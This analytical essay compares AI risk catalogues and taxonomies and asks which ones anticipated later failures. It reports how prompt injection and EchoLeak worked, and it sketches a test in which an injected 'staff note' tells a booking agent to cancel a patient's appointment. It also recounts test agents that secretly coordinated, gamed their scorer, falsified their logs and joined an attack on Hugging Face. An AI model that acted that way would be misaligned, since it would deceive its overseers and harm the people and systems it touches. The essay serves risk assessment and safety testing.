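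Correlated failures are another example. Suppose ten hospitals use diagnostic software, and each product has a 10% chance of missing a certain disease in one group of patients. If the hospitals use ten products that fail independently, the probability that all ten miss the disease is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same product, the probability is 10%, and a second opinion from another hospital's software won't help. Someone who analysed one hospital at a time would get 10% in both cases.

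Wisakanto and colleagues agree that traditional methods are insufficient for AI, so they extend them with "propagation operators", which are named ways for a risk to spread or change as it moves through society. They apply two of these to biased medical diagnoses: accrual, in which small harms add up as the system treats more patients, and correlation, in which the same bias spreads as other healthcare providers adopt similar models.

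An assessor can apply an operator to a known risk the way a HAZOP team applies a guide word to a pipe. Using "correlation", the assessor would ask what happens if every hospital buys the same software. The assessor can then estimate the effect with a numerical model if a good one exists. For most social effects, Wisakanto and colleagues expect to rely on structured expert judgement, and for very uncertain ones they only describe the causal links.

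This is a good reply about finding hazards, because an assessor can notice the danger of shared software without predicting how many hospitals will buy it. The sceptic has a stronger case about probabilities, because experts who have never seen a comparable event may be wrong by a large factor, and feedback between companies can make a small error much worse.

STPA might also help with the competing companies. An analyst who drew the control structure would look for someone with the authority to stop all of them from cutting their tests, and might find that nobody has it. Barrett and colleagues leave the analysis of systems that have no single controller to later work. They argue, though, that modelling a system can be worthwhile even if no effective control is possible, because the model may persuade the designers not to build the system.

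## Which catalogues had a place for failures that later occurred?

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, so outsiders can't easily check them against later failures. Risk catalogues are easier to check because they are public and dated. One can take a failure that surprised people and see whether catalogues published before it had an entry for it.

Five well-known AI failures make a reasonable first test. Each catalogue gets one of three scores for each failure:

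- **Named** means that an entry describes the failure mode or its mechanism.
- **Broad** means that an entry fits, but would also fit many unrelated failures.
- **Absent** means that no entry fits.

The scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably move several of them by one step. Hindsight also makes it easy to see a match that nobody would have seen at the time.

### The five failures

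In September 2022, programmers showed publicly that users could override a language model's instructions by typing new ones. One of them, Simon Willison, called the attack prompt injection. A later form of the attack, which puts the new instructions in an email or a web page, worked on the refund agent.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unexpected result from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. After they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. They found this by accident.

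On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In 2025, journalists and doctors described people who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots, and others whose delusions had deepened over long chatbot conversations. A person can depend on a chatbot without having delusions, so dependence and delusion get separate scores.

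In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

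### Four general catalogues

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) sorts accidents by failure mechanism, meaning where the design went wrong. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists applications. Its 2021 draft predates prompt injection, and its final version predates the other failures.

The other two catalogues have mixed indexes. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues list 21 risks in six areas. As in their 2022 catalogue, most areas are kinds of harm, but one is malicious use. The researchers intended the list as an exercise in foresight and marked each risk as observed or anticipated.

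Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* lists the twelve categories in NIST's July 2024 Generative AI Profile. Some are harms, such as environmental impacts and harmful bias. Others are things a model does, such as "confabulation" (inventing facts), or things a person might use it for, such as getting information about weapons. Tech Policy Press says the profile mostly covers current risks, so NIST had less reason to include failures that nobody had seen.

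| Failure | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Annex III (2021 draft, then 2024) | NIST profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, 2022 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Published later |
| Harm spreading from narrow fine-tuning, 2025 | Broad | Absent | Absent | Broad |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, 2025 | Named | Broad | Absent | Broad |
| Emotional dependence, 2025 | Absent | Broad | Absent | Named |
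| Delusion, 2025 | Absent | Broad | Absent | Broad |
| Coordination among OpenAI agents, 2026 | Broad | Absent | Absent | Broad |

Of the 23 scores, 2 are "named", 9 are "broad" and 12 are "absent". The success rate is 48% (11 of 23) if broad entries count as successes and 9% if only named entries do. The choice of how to count the vaguest headings can therefore support either the claim that a catalogue predicted later failures or the claim that it didn't.

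The two "named" scores come from different kinds of catalogue. *Concrete Problems* includes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designer wanted, as when a chatbot wins approval by flattering people. NIST's profile has a category called "Human-AI Configuration", which includes over-reliance (DLA Piper, 2024) and "emotional entanglement". The latter is close to what happened to some chatbot users a year later.

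All three catalogues that predate prompt injection omit it. *Concrete Problems* covers accidents but not malice. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper includes people who use a model to write malicious code, but not people who attack the model itself. In the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues likewise list no risks from that paper under attacks on AI systems. NIST included prompt injection, but only after almost two years of public attacks.

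Some failures are absent because a catalogue deliberately limited its scope. Weidinger and colleagues cover risks from operating language models, not from training them. They also exclude risks that depend on abilities several years away, so they can't be faulted for missing the July 2026 agents. They warned that they had probably missed risks that would only become clear later.

Annex III has the worst scores, but it was written to set out which uses need strict rules, so it is fairer to check whether it listed the settings in which the failures occurred. It did not list general conversation, a fine-tuning experiment or an internal test of hacking. It did list some uses that prompt injection can affect, such as filtering job applications, but nothing in the list would lead a reader to think of prompt injection.

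OpenAI's own safety framework does better as a list of harmful applications, because its 2025 edition has a heading for cyberattacks. That heading draws attention to how well agents can hack, which the July test measured, but the more surprising failure was in how the agents behaved during the test.

The sample is biased towards well-known failures. These may be easier to anticipate than obscure ones, or they may be well known because nobody anticipated them. The scoring also favours long catalogues, because it doesn't penalise them for listing failures that never happen.

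### What a tester could have tried

A category is much more useful if it suggests an experiment. Unlike "information security", "prompt injection" suggests one, since a tester can hide an instruction in a document and see whether the model follows it.

"Misalignment" is even less helpful. Google DeepMind's 2025 definition, a system that knowingly causes harm its developer doesn't want, fits the July agents. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. But a tester who had read only the definition would not have known to look for messages between agents or attempts to fool a scorer.

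"Reward hacking" suggests better tests. A tester could give an agent an impossible task and see whether it cheats. OpenAI did this by accident in July 2026. A tester could also describe a terrible business plan to a chatbot rewarded for users' approval and see whether it praises the plan.

A company can miss even a well-named failure if it doesn't test for it. Researchers had been measuring sycophancy in language models for more than two years when OpenAI released the flattering update. OpenAI said afterwards that its staff had discussed the risk, but that its tests before launch did not track it. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. A better catalogue would probably have made no difference here.

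For the July agents, a specialised catalogue came much closer than the four general ones. A 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies how AI systems interact, covers risks from groups of agents. The foundation's announcement, *New report*, gives its three main failure modes:

- miscoordination, when agents with the same goal fail to work together
- conflict, when agents with different goals fail to cooperate
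- collusion, when agents cooperate in ways that people don't want

Slattery and colleagues drew on the report when they added multi-agent risks to the Repository as its 24th subdomain. Paris Peace Forum's *MIT AI Risk Repository* (2025) still describes the version with 23. The new subdomain includes the risk that colluding agents get around safeguards and develop hidden channels of communication. It predates the attack on Hugging Face by more than a year and deserves a score of "named".

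The subdomain's example would have helped a tester only partly. It describes AI systems hiding messages in ordinary text so that an equally capable overseer doesn't notice. A tester who followed it would have studied agents that were allowed to talk to each other. The July agents were not supposed to be able to talk, so the tester would also have needed to check whether isolated agents could find one another.

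The experiment can be simple. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that adding a single line to the agents' configuration that listed a shared message board was enough for them to start coordinating on it. When the line listed something else, none of 70 agents posted. No rule forbade messaging, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would break such a rule. The researchers also knew what to look for, which is the advantage a good catalogue entry is supposed to provide.

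Another test of the entries is whether they would have prepared an investigator for what surprised her. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had got wrong before she joined METR's investigation. An entry for "collusion" might have prepared her for one of them, the illicit messages. An entry for "reward hacking" might have prepared her for another, that most of the agents wanted information about the scorer rather than the answers. A third was that the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which OpenAI's framework covers only broadly, under a heading for undermining safeguards.

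The other two surprises are harder to match to a catalogue entry. Cotra had expected a few agents, but there were more than a thousand. She also had not expected some of them to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The Repository's nearest match is a remark that new goals can arise at the level of the group, which is too general for anyone to have designed a test for self-sacrifice from it.

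Of the five failures, the fine-tuning result would have been the hardest to find with a catalogue. "Distributional shift" in *Concrete Problems* covers systems that behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't suggest training a model on bad code and then asking it about humanity. The HAZOP guide word "as well as" comes closer, because a team applying it to fine-tuning would ask what else a model might learn from the examples. That question is easier to think of in hindsight, and a team asking it in 2024 might have concluded that the model would learn little else.

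Catalogues named emotional dependence, but it is slow to test for. A tester can check for prompt injection in a minute, while detecting dependence may take weeks of conversation with the same person. Delusion still lacks a precise entry in some newer catalogues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) separates emotional risks, such as misplaced attachment, from risks to what people believe. It notes that flattering output can affect how people form beliefs, which suggests that testers might start with flattery.

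### Most documents cover a third of the subdomains

Five failures are too few to show how much catalogues usually miss. The 2025 version of the MIT Repository gives a broader picture, because Slattery and colleagues checked which of the 24 subdomains each source document mentions. They could do this for 63 of the 65 documents.

The median document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains. The 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues mentions 13, and NIST's profile mentions 10. The catalogue of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues has the highest score in the full table, at 19. It sorts mainly by cause, but it is also long and deliberately broad, so its score is not good evidence for the index.

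Some subjects are much easier to find than others. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the documents, competitive pressure between developers in 21% and multi-agent risks in only 5%. If someone picked documents at random, the chance of finding multi-agent risks in at least one of *n* documents would be about:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This reaches 50% only at about 14 documents, so a team that starts from one or two popular catalogues will probably have no entry for agents that cooperate against the team's wishes.

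A low score may reflect a document's scope rather than a fault. A paper about alignment has no need to discuss carbon emissions, but the Repository's figures count both subjects equally. A tick shows only that a document mentions something in a subdomain, perhaps in one vague sentence.

The figures also overstate coverage because the 24 subdomains come from the documents themselves, so a failure that no document mentions can't lower any document's score. For example, when Slattery and colleagues added the multi-agent subdomain, the score of a document that omitted those risks would have fallen, even though the document had not changed.

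### When one category takes half the cases

A catalogue can have a place for everything and still be of little use. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, a study of AI agents in workplaces, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) asked 26 workers to classify five risk scenarios each, using three taxonomies. With the Repository's taxonomy, 52% of the classifications went into one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The workers nearly always found a category, so the taxonomy looked easy to use, but the researchers concluded that the categories didn't match the risks well.

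A family doctor in the study, whose scenario involved a patient receiving the wrong medication, said that the Repository's taxonomy emphasised the technical failure over the danger to the patient. La Malfa and colleagues' own taxonomy, which describes consequences in the workplace, scored 5.75 for ease of use on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.46 for a taxonomy for generative AI. This is modest evidence that workers prefer to file risks by what happens to people and businesses. The study did not test which taxonomy would help them think of new risks.

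La Malfa and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with ten established classifications, including the Repository. To build the taxonomy, they had a language model generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations. They added 222 workplace incidents and 11 other documented failures, then sorted them all into 15 categories. They scored each of the ten classifications as a full, partial or missing match for each category.

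Nine of the ten catalogues had a full match for discriminatory outcomes. Only two had one for erroneous actions, the largest category in the study. None had a full match for strategic failures or for operational failures, such as an agent that brings work to a halt, and eight had no match at all for operational failures.

The comparison favours the new taxonomy because its designers chose the categories and then looked for them in other catalogues. Anyone with a specialised catalogue would find gaps in general ones this way. The generated scenarios were also not very novel. Workers rated their originality 2.96 out of 5, and a second language model rated it 1.80.

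A team that used only the generated scenarios or only the real incidents would have missed something important. Gradual loss of skill and oversight made up 21% of the scenarios but rarely appears in incident reports. None of the 8,356 scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that exists only because of the real incidents.

A missing category can also inflate a broad one. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* classified risks that developers reported in model cards, the documents that describe a model to its users. With the Repository's taxonomy, 44% of the risks fell under discrimination and toxicity. A taxonomy from DeepMind had no category for failures of the model itself, so many of these failures were counted under representation and toxicity, which made up more than 62% of the risks. Someone who saw only the second result could easily conclude that developers worry about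 little besides offensive or unfair output.

### Copied warnings

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* also provides evidence of how much developers copy from one another. In July 2024, the researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards, from which the researchers drew 2,863 distinct risks.

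Many developers start from someone else's model, and the researchers suspect that they keep its risk section too, which would be an innocent explanation for much of the copying. But the new version may fail in new ways. In an extreme case, the fine-tuning result of February 2025, a small amount of further training changed the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. A warning copied from the original model would have been wrong about that behaviour, which was the most important thing to warn about.

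When developers copy a popular document's list of risks, they also copy its gaps. Someone who reads twenty model cards may then think that twenty developers independently found no other risks.

Research catalogues draw heavily on earlier ones, but they do more than copy them. The Repository took its first domains from a later version of the list by Weidinger and colleagues, which had no place for failures of the AI system itself, so Slattery and colleagues added a seventh domain for them. They also added multi-agent risks after another group had written about them. A catalogue built only from other catalogues can include a failure only after someone else has described it.

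### Failures that reach the news

Records of real incidents don't depend on earlier catalogues, so they can reveal what catalogues leave out. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, 967 entries in an early version of the Repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which is based on media reports.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' entries | Incidents |
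|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The researchers conclude that both groups have blind spots for malicious use and misinformation. This seems right for developers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of the incidents, but only 4% of the developers' warnings were about malicious use of any kind. One developer warned only that a video model "outputs realistic faces", without suggesting a precaution against any of the many harms this could lead to.

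The conclusion is less convincing for researchers, who gave malicious use a 17% share when it made up 22% of incidents. A catalogue needs only one good entry on fraud, no matter how common fraud is. The percentages can therefore show that a risk was neglected, but not whether a catalogue lacked an entry for it.

The incident records also have gaps, because they contain only what journalists reported. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than the slow loss of a professional skill. The researchers therefore describe the attention given to social and economic harms as forward-looking.

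The events of 2025 support keeping categories that have few recorded incidents. In the incident data, which ended in January 2025, over-reliance and loss of agency accounted for only 2% of incidents. Anyone using these figures to shorten a catalogue would have considered removing that category just before reports of dependent and deluded chatbot users began to spread. Attacks on AI systems made up only about 1% of incidents, but Microsoft's testers later found that prompt injection was their most reliable way into working agents.

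### What users noticed first

Social media posts can reveal harms before journalists report on them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then sorted the complaints into 12 categories with 47 subcategories, without starting from an expert's list.

Two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the Repository's 24 subdomains. It fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3. Those it missed included AI welfare and the concentration of power, which few people would report as personal experiences.

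The taxonomy also had entries that the researchers found in no expert list. One was grief after a company changes or withdraws an AI companion, described in about 8,500 posts. Many of these appeared in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, then retired it permanently in February 2026, and the posts increased again. Both increases were visible within days, but the researchers analysed the posts later and raised no alarm at the time.

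The entry is specific enough to help a company plan a chatbot's retirement. The company could warn users in advance, let them save their conversations and phase out the old version. The nearest heading in the Repository, "Over-reliance", might lead the company to discourage attachment but not to plan for the chatbot's retirement.

General frustration was by far the most common category, at 45% of posts. The results are noisy, however. In a sample the researchers checked, about 30% of the posts that the model had kept were not really about harm from AI. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general public.

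The July 2026 incident shows the limits of this approach, because the data ended on 30 June, about a week before the agents began to communicate. The taxonomy had entries for runaway agent actions and prompt injection, but none for agents secretly working together. Users could hardly have reported it, since the agents were inside a company's test and even the company had not expected them to meet. Researchers at the Cooperative AI Foundation had already described collusion by thinking about how agents might interact.

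### Misses that another index would have prevented

A different index would have helped with some of these failures but not others.

| Failure | Index that might have helped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Failure mechanism, with attacks included | Programmers already knew that outside text could act as a command |
| Harm spreading from narrow fine-tuning | Possibly stage of development | A heading for fine-tuning gives people a reason to ask what else a model learns |
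| Flattering GPT-4o update | None needed | Reward hacking and sycophancy already had names |
| Emotional dependence | Application | A heading for companionship makes attachment an obvious concern |
| Delusion | Application together with mechanism | Flattery is more dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality |
| Coordination among OpenAI agents | Failure mechanism, with interactions included | Catalogues of multi-agent risks already had collusion |
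| Grief over a withdrawn companion | Application | People who know how users treat companions can imagine losing one |
| An agent that halts a company's work | Harm domain, with organisations included | Most lists consider harm to people and society |

Sorting by mechanism would probably have helped most with prompt injection and coordination between agents, but only if the catalogue also covered attackers and groups of agents. Both problems can occur in almost any application, and both resemble things that engineers or economists had already studied. *Concrete Problems* sorts by mechanism, but it considers accidents in single systems, so it had no entry for prompt injection and only a broad one for coordination.

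Sorting by application would have helped most with dependence and grief. Neither is obvious from a list of technical mechanisms, because a chatbot that causes them may be working as its designer intended. But the catalogue would need a heading for "companionship" or "emotional support", and Annex III, which sorts by application, has neither.

The fine-tuning result is the only one of the five whose mechanism was largely unknown in advance. A good index might have led someone to run the experiment earlier and given the result an obvious place once someone had found it, but it could not have supplied the finding itself.

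A new index would not fix copied documents or skewed incident reports. Of the 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, 52,983 still had the blank template asking the developer to describe those risks.

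## Can one catalogue be sorted both ways?

Sorting by mechanism would probably have helped testers anticipate prompt injection, and sorting by application would have helped them anticipate users' grief when an AI companion is withdrawn. An editor who wants both benefits can store each entry once and give it several independent labels, or facets. Librarians call this faceted classification. The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan published an early system of this kind in 1933. It gives a book on treating tuberculosis in India separate labels for the disease, the treatment and the country. Online shops use the same idea when they let customers filter shoes by size and colour.

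The refund incident would have a single entry with the application "retail customer service", the mechanism "outside text taken as an instruction" and two harm labels, "loss of money" and "privacy". A shop owner could find it by application, a tester by mechanism and a lawyer by harm, and anyone counting entries would count it once.

Some catalogues already go partway toward sorting risks by both application and failure mechanism. The MIT AI Risk Repository labels its entries with two taxonomies, but neither records the mechanism. Eticas separates risks from mechanisms but publishes the mechanisms for only a few examples. The most important attempt is in European law.

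### Types, sources and four fixed risks

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". In an appendix to the chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues describe risks in several ways at once.

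| Part of the appendix | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | 5 | Risks to public health; risks to fundamental rights |
| Sources: capabilities | 14 | Long-term planning; evading human oversight |
| Sources: propensities | 10 | Discriminatory bias; colluding with other AI systems |
| Sources: affordances and context | 13 | Access to tools; number of users |
| Risks that developers must always assess | 4 | Loss of control; cyber offence |

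The five types are harm domains, and the other three are safety, public security and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues call the types "distinct but in some cases overlapping". The overlap causes no problem if a developer records each risk once and labels it with every type that fits.

The 37 sources are closer to mechanisms than to applications. The split between capabilities and propensities is useful because a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so, and testing for the ability is different from testing for the tendency. But some sources, such as offensive cyber capabilities, are named after harmful applications, and "misalignment with human intent" is often a result rather than a mechanism. The appendix has no separate facet for ordinary applications such as hiring or medicine.

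The four fixed risks combine types and sources in advance. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer has to assess them even if nothing about its model suggests a problem.

Collusion between AI systems was a well-chosen source, because the appendix listed it a year before OpenAI's agents secretly worked together in July 2026. But none of the 37 sources is prompt injection. The nearest is "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which describes an attacker who disables a model's safeguards. The refund agent's attacker didn't need to disable anything. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, so a developer who thinks of prompt injection can add it.

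### Identifying a systemic risk step by step

A developer that follows the Code has to do more than tick off the appendix. For the model inside the refund agent, the procedure might go like this:

1. **Compile a list of possible risks.** The developer starts from the five types and takes into account outside research, incidents, near misses and information about similar models. It might list the risk that criminals use doctored emails to rob thousands of companies' agents at once.
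2. **Analyse each risk's nature and sources.** This risk grows with the number of companies using the model, could spread quickly and needs only a few attackers. Its sources include access to tools and weak human oversight.
3. **Decide which risks are systemic.** Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.
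4. **Add the four fixed risks**, whatever the earlier steps produced.
5. **Write scenarios** for how each systemic risk could come about.

A developer could argue for excluding the doctored emails at the third step because weaker models also follow hidden instructions, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. A regulator could reply that companies trust only advanced models with their money. By then the developer has already found the failure, and the dispute is only over whether the Code requires it to do more.

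The developer then tests the model for each risk it has identified. Samwald and colleagues require some of this testing to be open-ended, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours". This open-ended testing is the part of the Code most likely to reveal a new mechanism, but it comes after the list of risks and is meant to improve understanding of a risk already on it. A tester investigating cyberattacks might never try the kind of conversation in which a model encourages delusions. The Code partly makes up for this by having developers use what they learn about a model, before and after release, in later rounds of risk identification.

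### What signatories have published

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The clearest public example from 2026 is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's framework under California's law on frontier AI. It lists four categories of systemic risk, the same four that the Code makes compulsory. OpenAI says it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and consults outside experts, but it doesn't describe the steps or name any risk it considered and rejected. Readers can't tell whether the company searched all five types and found nothing else, or simply adopted the compulsory four.

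OpenAI's treatment of manipulation also seems to fall short of the Code, which requires measurable risk tiers for each of the four fixed risks, defined at least partly by what the model can do. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing the model beforehand. That may well be true, but the Code still requires tiers. The document is a public summary, and the full version, to which the Commission's AI Office is entitled, may contain more.

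The loss-of-control tiers have a different gap in that they don't mention groups of agents. They describe what a single model can do, such as evading monitoring or acquiring resources. The Code includes collusion in its list of sources, but OpenAI's published thresholds don't include it.

Earlier evidence suggests that other companies share OpenAI's problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. Even a company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored only 47%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on categories chosen in advance.

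The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), published a month earlier, compares how companies identify new risks. Anthropic's policy at the time had no specific step before release for finding new kinds of risk, although the company used trial attacks and paid outsiders to report flaws. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other areas could cause severe harm. Meta had a more definite process. It held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and then designed tests for them. Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

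Both comparisons are based on what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and both predate enforcement. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The answers could show how companies drew up their lists, but outsiders can't see them.

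Even then, the AI Office might struggle to compare them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that developers still partly define for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would amount to one more facet and would not tell developers which choice to make. Two companies can both label a risk "loss of control" and report it as acceptable, but a reader also needs to know what each would have counted as unacceptable.

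### The same agent in two offices

Critics object that a list attached to a model leaves out the settings where people use the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that rules built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when people deploy agents.

They give the example of a vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees discounts when they asked. Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as chief executive, and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The model and its tools were the same in both offices, so a list of the model's capabilities and propensities could not have explained the difference. The difference probably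 came from the customers, since journalists had good reason to test what they could talk the agent into.

The Code anticipates this objection. The chapter covers only models, but its preamble says that developers should also consider the system around the model, the software the model may become part of and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Many of the 13 affordances and contextual factors also concern the model's surroundings, including the level of human oversight, the number of users and the motives of attackers. Developers must also tell the AI Office their assumptions about how people would use the model.

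This is a good answer to the charge that the Code ignores context. It is less convincing for applications a developer can't foresee, which are the most likely to produce surprises. Monitoring after release can help with these. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and signatories discussed how data on real use could supplement pre-release tests and inform the signatories' risk assessments.

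Small harms can still go unrecorded. Suppose doctored emails cost a million shops $180 each, or $180 million in total. OpenAI's definition gives more than $1 billion in property losses from a single incident as an example of what counts as systemic. A company that relied on that example could treat the emails as a million minor incidents. The Code's description of a risk that grows with a model's reach fits the emails much better.

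### Weaknesses, attacks and vulnerabilities

Software security specialists have been separating these things for decades. The US research organisation MITRE has long maintained three linked lists, each with its own kind of entry.

| List | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A type of flaw | A program puts outside text into a database command without making it harmless |
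| Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) | A method of attack | Typing part of a database command into a web form |
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | One flaw in a particular product | The order form in one version of a shop's software has this flaw |

A CVE record can link to the CWE entry for the underlying weakness, which can in turn link to the attacks that exploit it. If the same weakness appears in a thousand products, security staff need a thousand CVE records but only one explanation of the weakness and its remedies. Anyone reading those records can also see at once that they share a cause.

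CWE shows that one catalogue can be sorted more than one way. Its editors publish several "views" of the same entries, including one arranged around concepts familiar to programmers and another for researchers who study how weaknesses behave. Each entry keeps the same number in every view.

The lists can also cover AI vulnerabilities. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a vulnerability in its Copilot assistant that researchers had named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could later reveal the recipient's private data while answering an ordinary question. The flaw has a CVE number, and CWE has had an entry for prompt injection since November 2024. But prompt injection had been public since September 2022, and the editors took about two years to add a weakness that already had a name, so even well-linked lists can be incomplete.

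The comparison also has limits. A CVE record describes a flaw in a product, which its maker can usually fix. The shop's decision to let an agent pay refunds without review isn't a flaw of that kind, and neither is a chatbot's gradual effect on a lonely user. The three lists are also about security, so most of the harm domains in an AI catalogue fall outside their scope.

### Incidents with uncertain causes

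The AI Incident Database applies facets to failures that have already happened. It stores each incident once, with the news reports about it, and people can label it under several schemes. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor designed one of these schemes, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical failure caused the incident. For the refund agent, these would be customer service, a language model and a failure to distinguish data from instructions.

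News reports seldom explain how a system failed, so GMF lets annotators mark a label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. An annotator who read only that a shop's agent had paid a stranger could record a potential prompt injection and a potential mix-up of order numbers. If a later investigation confirmed one and ruled out the other, the annotator could update the labels without moving the incident to another category.

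The scheme covers only technical causes, so it would not record that nobody at the shop reviewed small refunds. Other schemes in the database do record harms and circumstances.

The software accompanying IBM's AI Risk Atlas links its entries to those in other catalogues and records whether each IBM entry is an exact match, a close match, broader or narrower. A company that keeps its records under NIST's headings can therefore look up the corresponding IBM entries without merging the two lists. However, the links connect names, so even an exact match between two "data leak" entries would not show which mechanism either one refers to.

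### Nine cells for one model

People can cross facets to form a grid, which helps them search for new failures. In the earlier example, an engineer crossed the steps of the refund service with guide words. The developer of the underlying model can instead cross failure mechanisms with applications.

Suppose three customers use the model. The shop uses it for refunds, a hospital uses it to book appointments, and a publisher has built it into an app for writing stories. The app accepts only what the writer types and has no connection to other agents. All the records below are invented.

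| Mechanism | Shop refunds | Hospital appointments | Story app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes outside text as an instruction | **Known:** a doctored email produces a refund | **Blank** | **Impossible:** no outside text reaches the model |
| Invents a fact | **Known:** the agent promises a refund that the rules don't allow | **Known:** the agent confirms an appointment that doesn't exist | **Blank** |
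| Interferes with another agent | **Blank** | **Known:** two departments' agents keep moving the same appointment | **Impossible:** no other agents |

The grid has four known failures, two impossible combinations and three blanks. Each blank is a question that nobody has answered yet.

The developer can turn the hospital's blank into a test by combining the trigger from the known failure in the same row with the design intent from the column. The trigger is text that looks like a note from staff. The intent is that the agent gives the sender an open slot and leaves everyone else's appointments alone. A tester sets up a copy of the booking system with invented patients, so nobody is hurt, and sends two emails asking for an appointment. The emails are identical except that one ends with a "staff note" telling the agent to cancel the next patient's appointment and give that slot to the sender.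 If the agent cancels appointments only when the note is there, the blank becomes a known failure.

The shop's blank suggests a different test. The refund agent might wait for the courier's agent to confirm that a parcel is lost, while the courier's agent waits to see whether the shop issues a refund. A tester could connect copies of both agents, report a missing parcel and see whether the customer ever gets an answer.

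The story app's cell is blank, but invention can still be a failure there. A writer might ask for a novel about a living politician with a factual afterword. A tester could request this and check whether the afterword accuses the politician of a crime that never happened. Someone in a hurry would probably have marked the cell "impossible", since novelists want the model to invent things.

Even if the hospital's agent ignores the staff note in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate for that kind of email could still be about 3%, because an agent with that rate would have a 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5% chance of passing all 100. Attackers will also try other wordings until one works. The cell should therefore read "no failures in 100 trials" rather than "safe", and include the date and model version.

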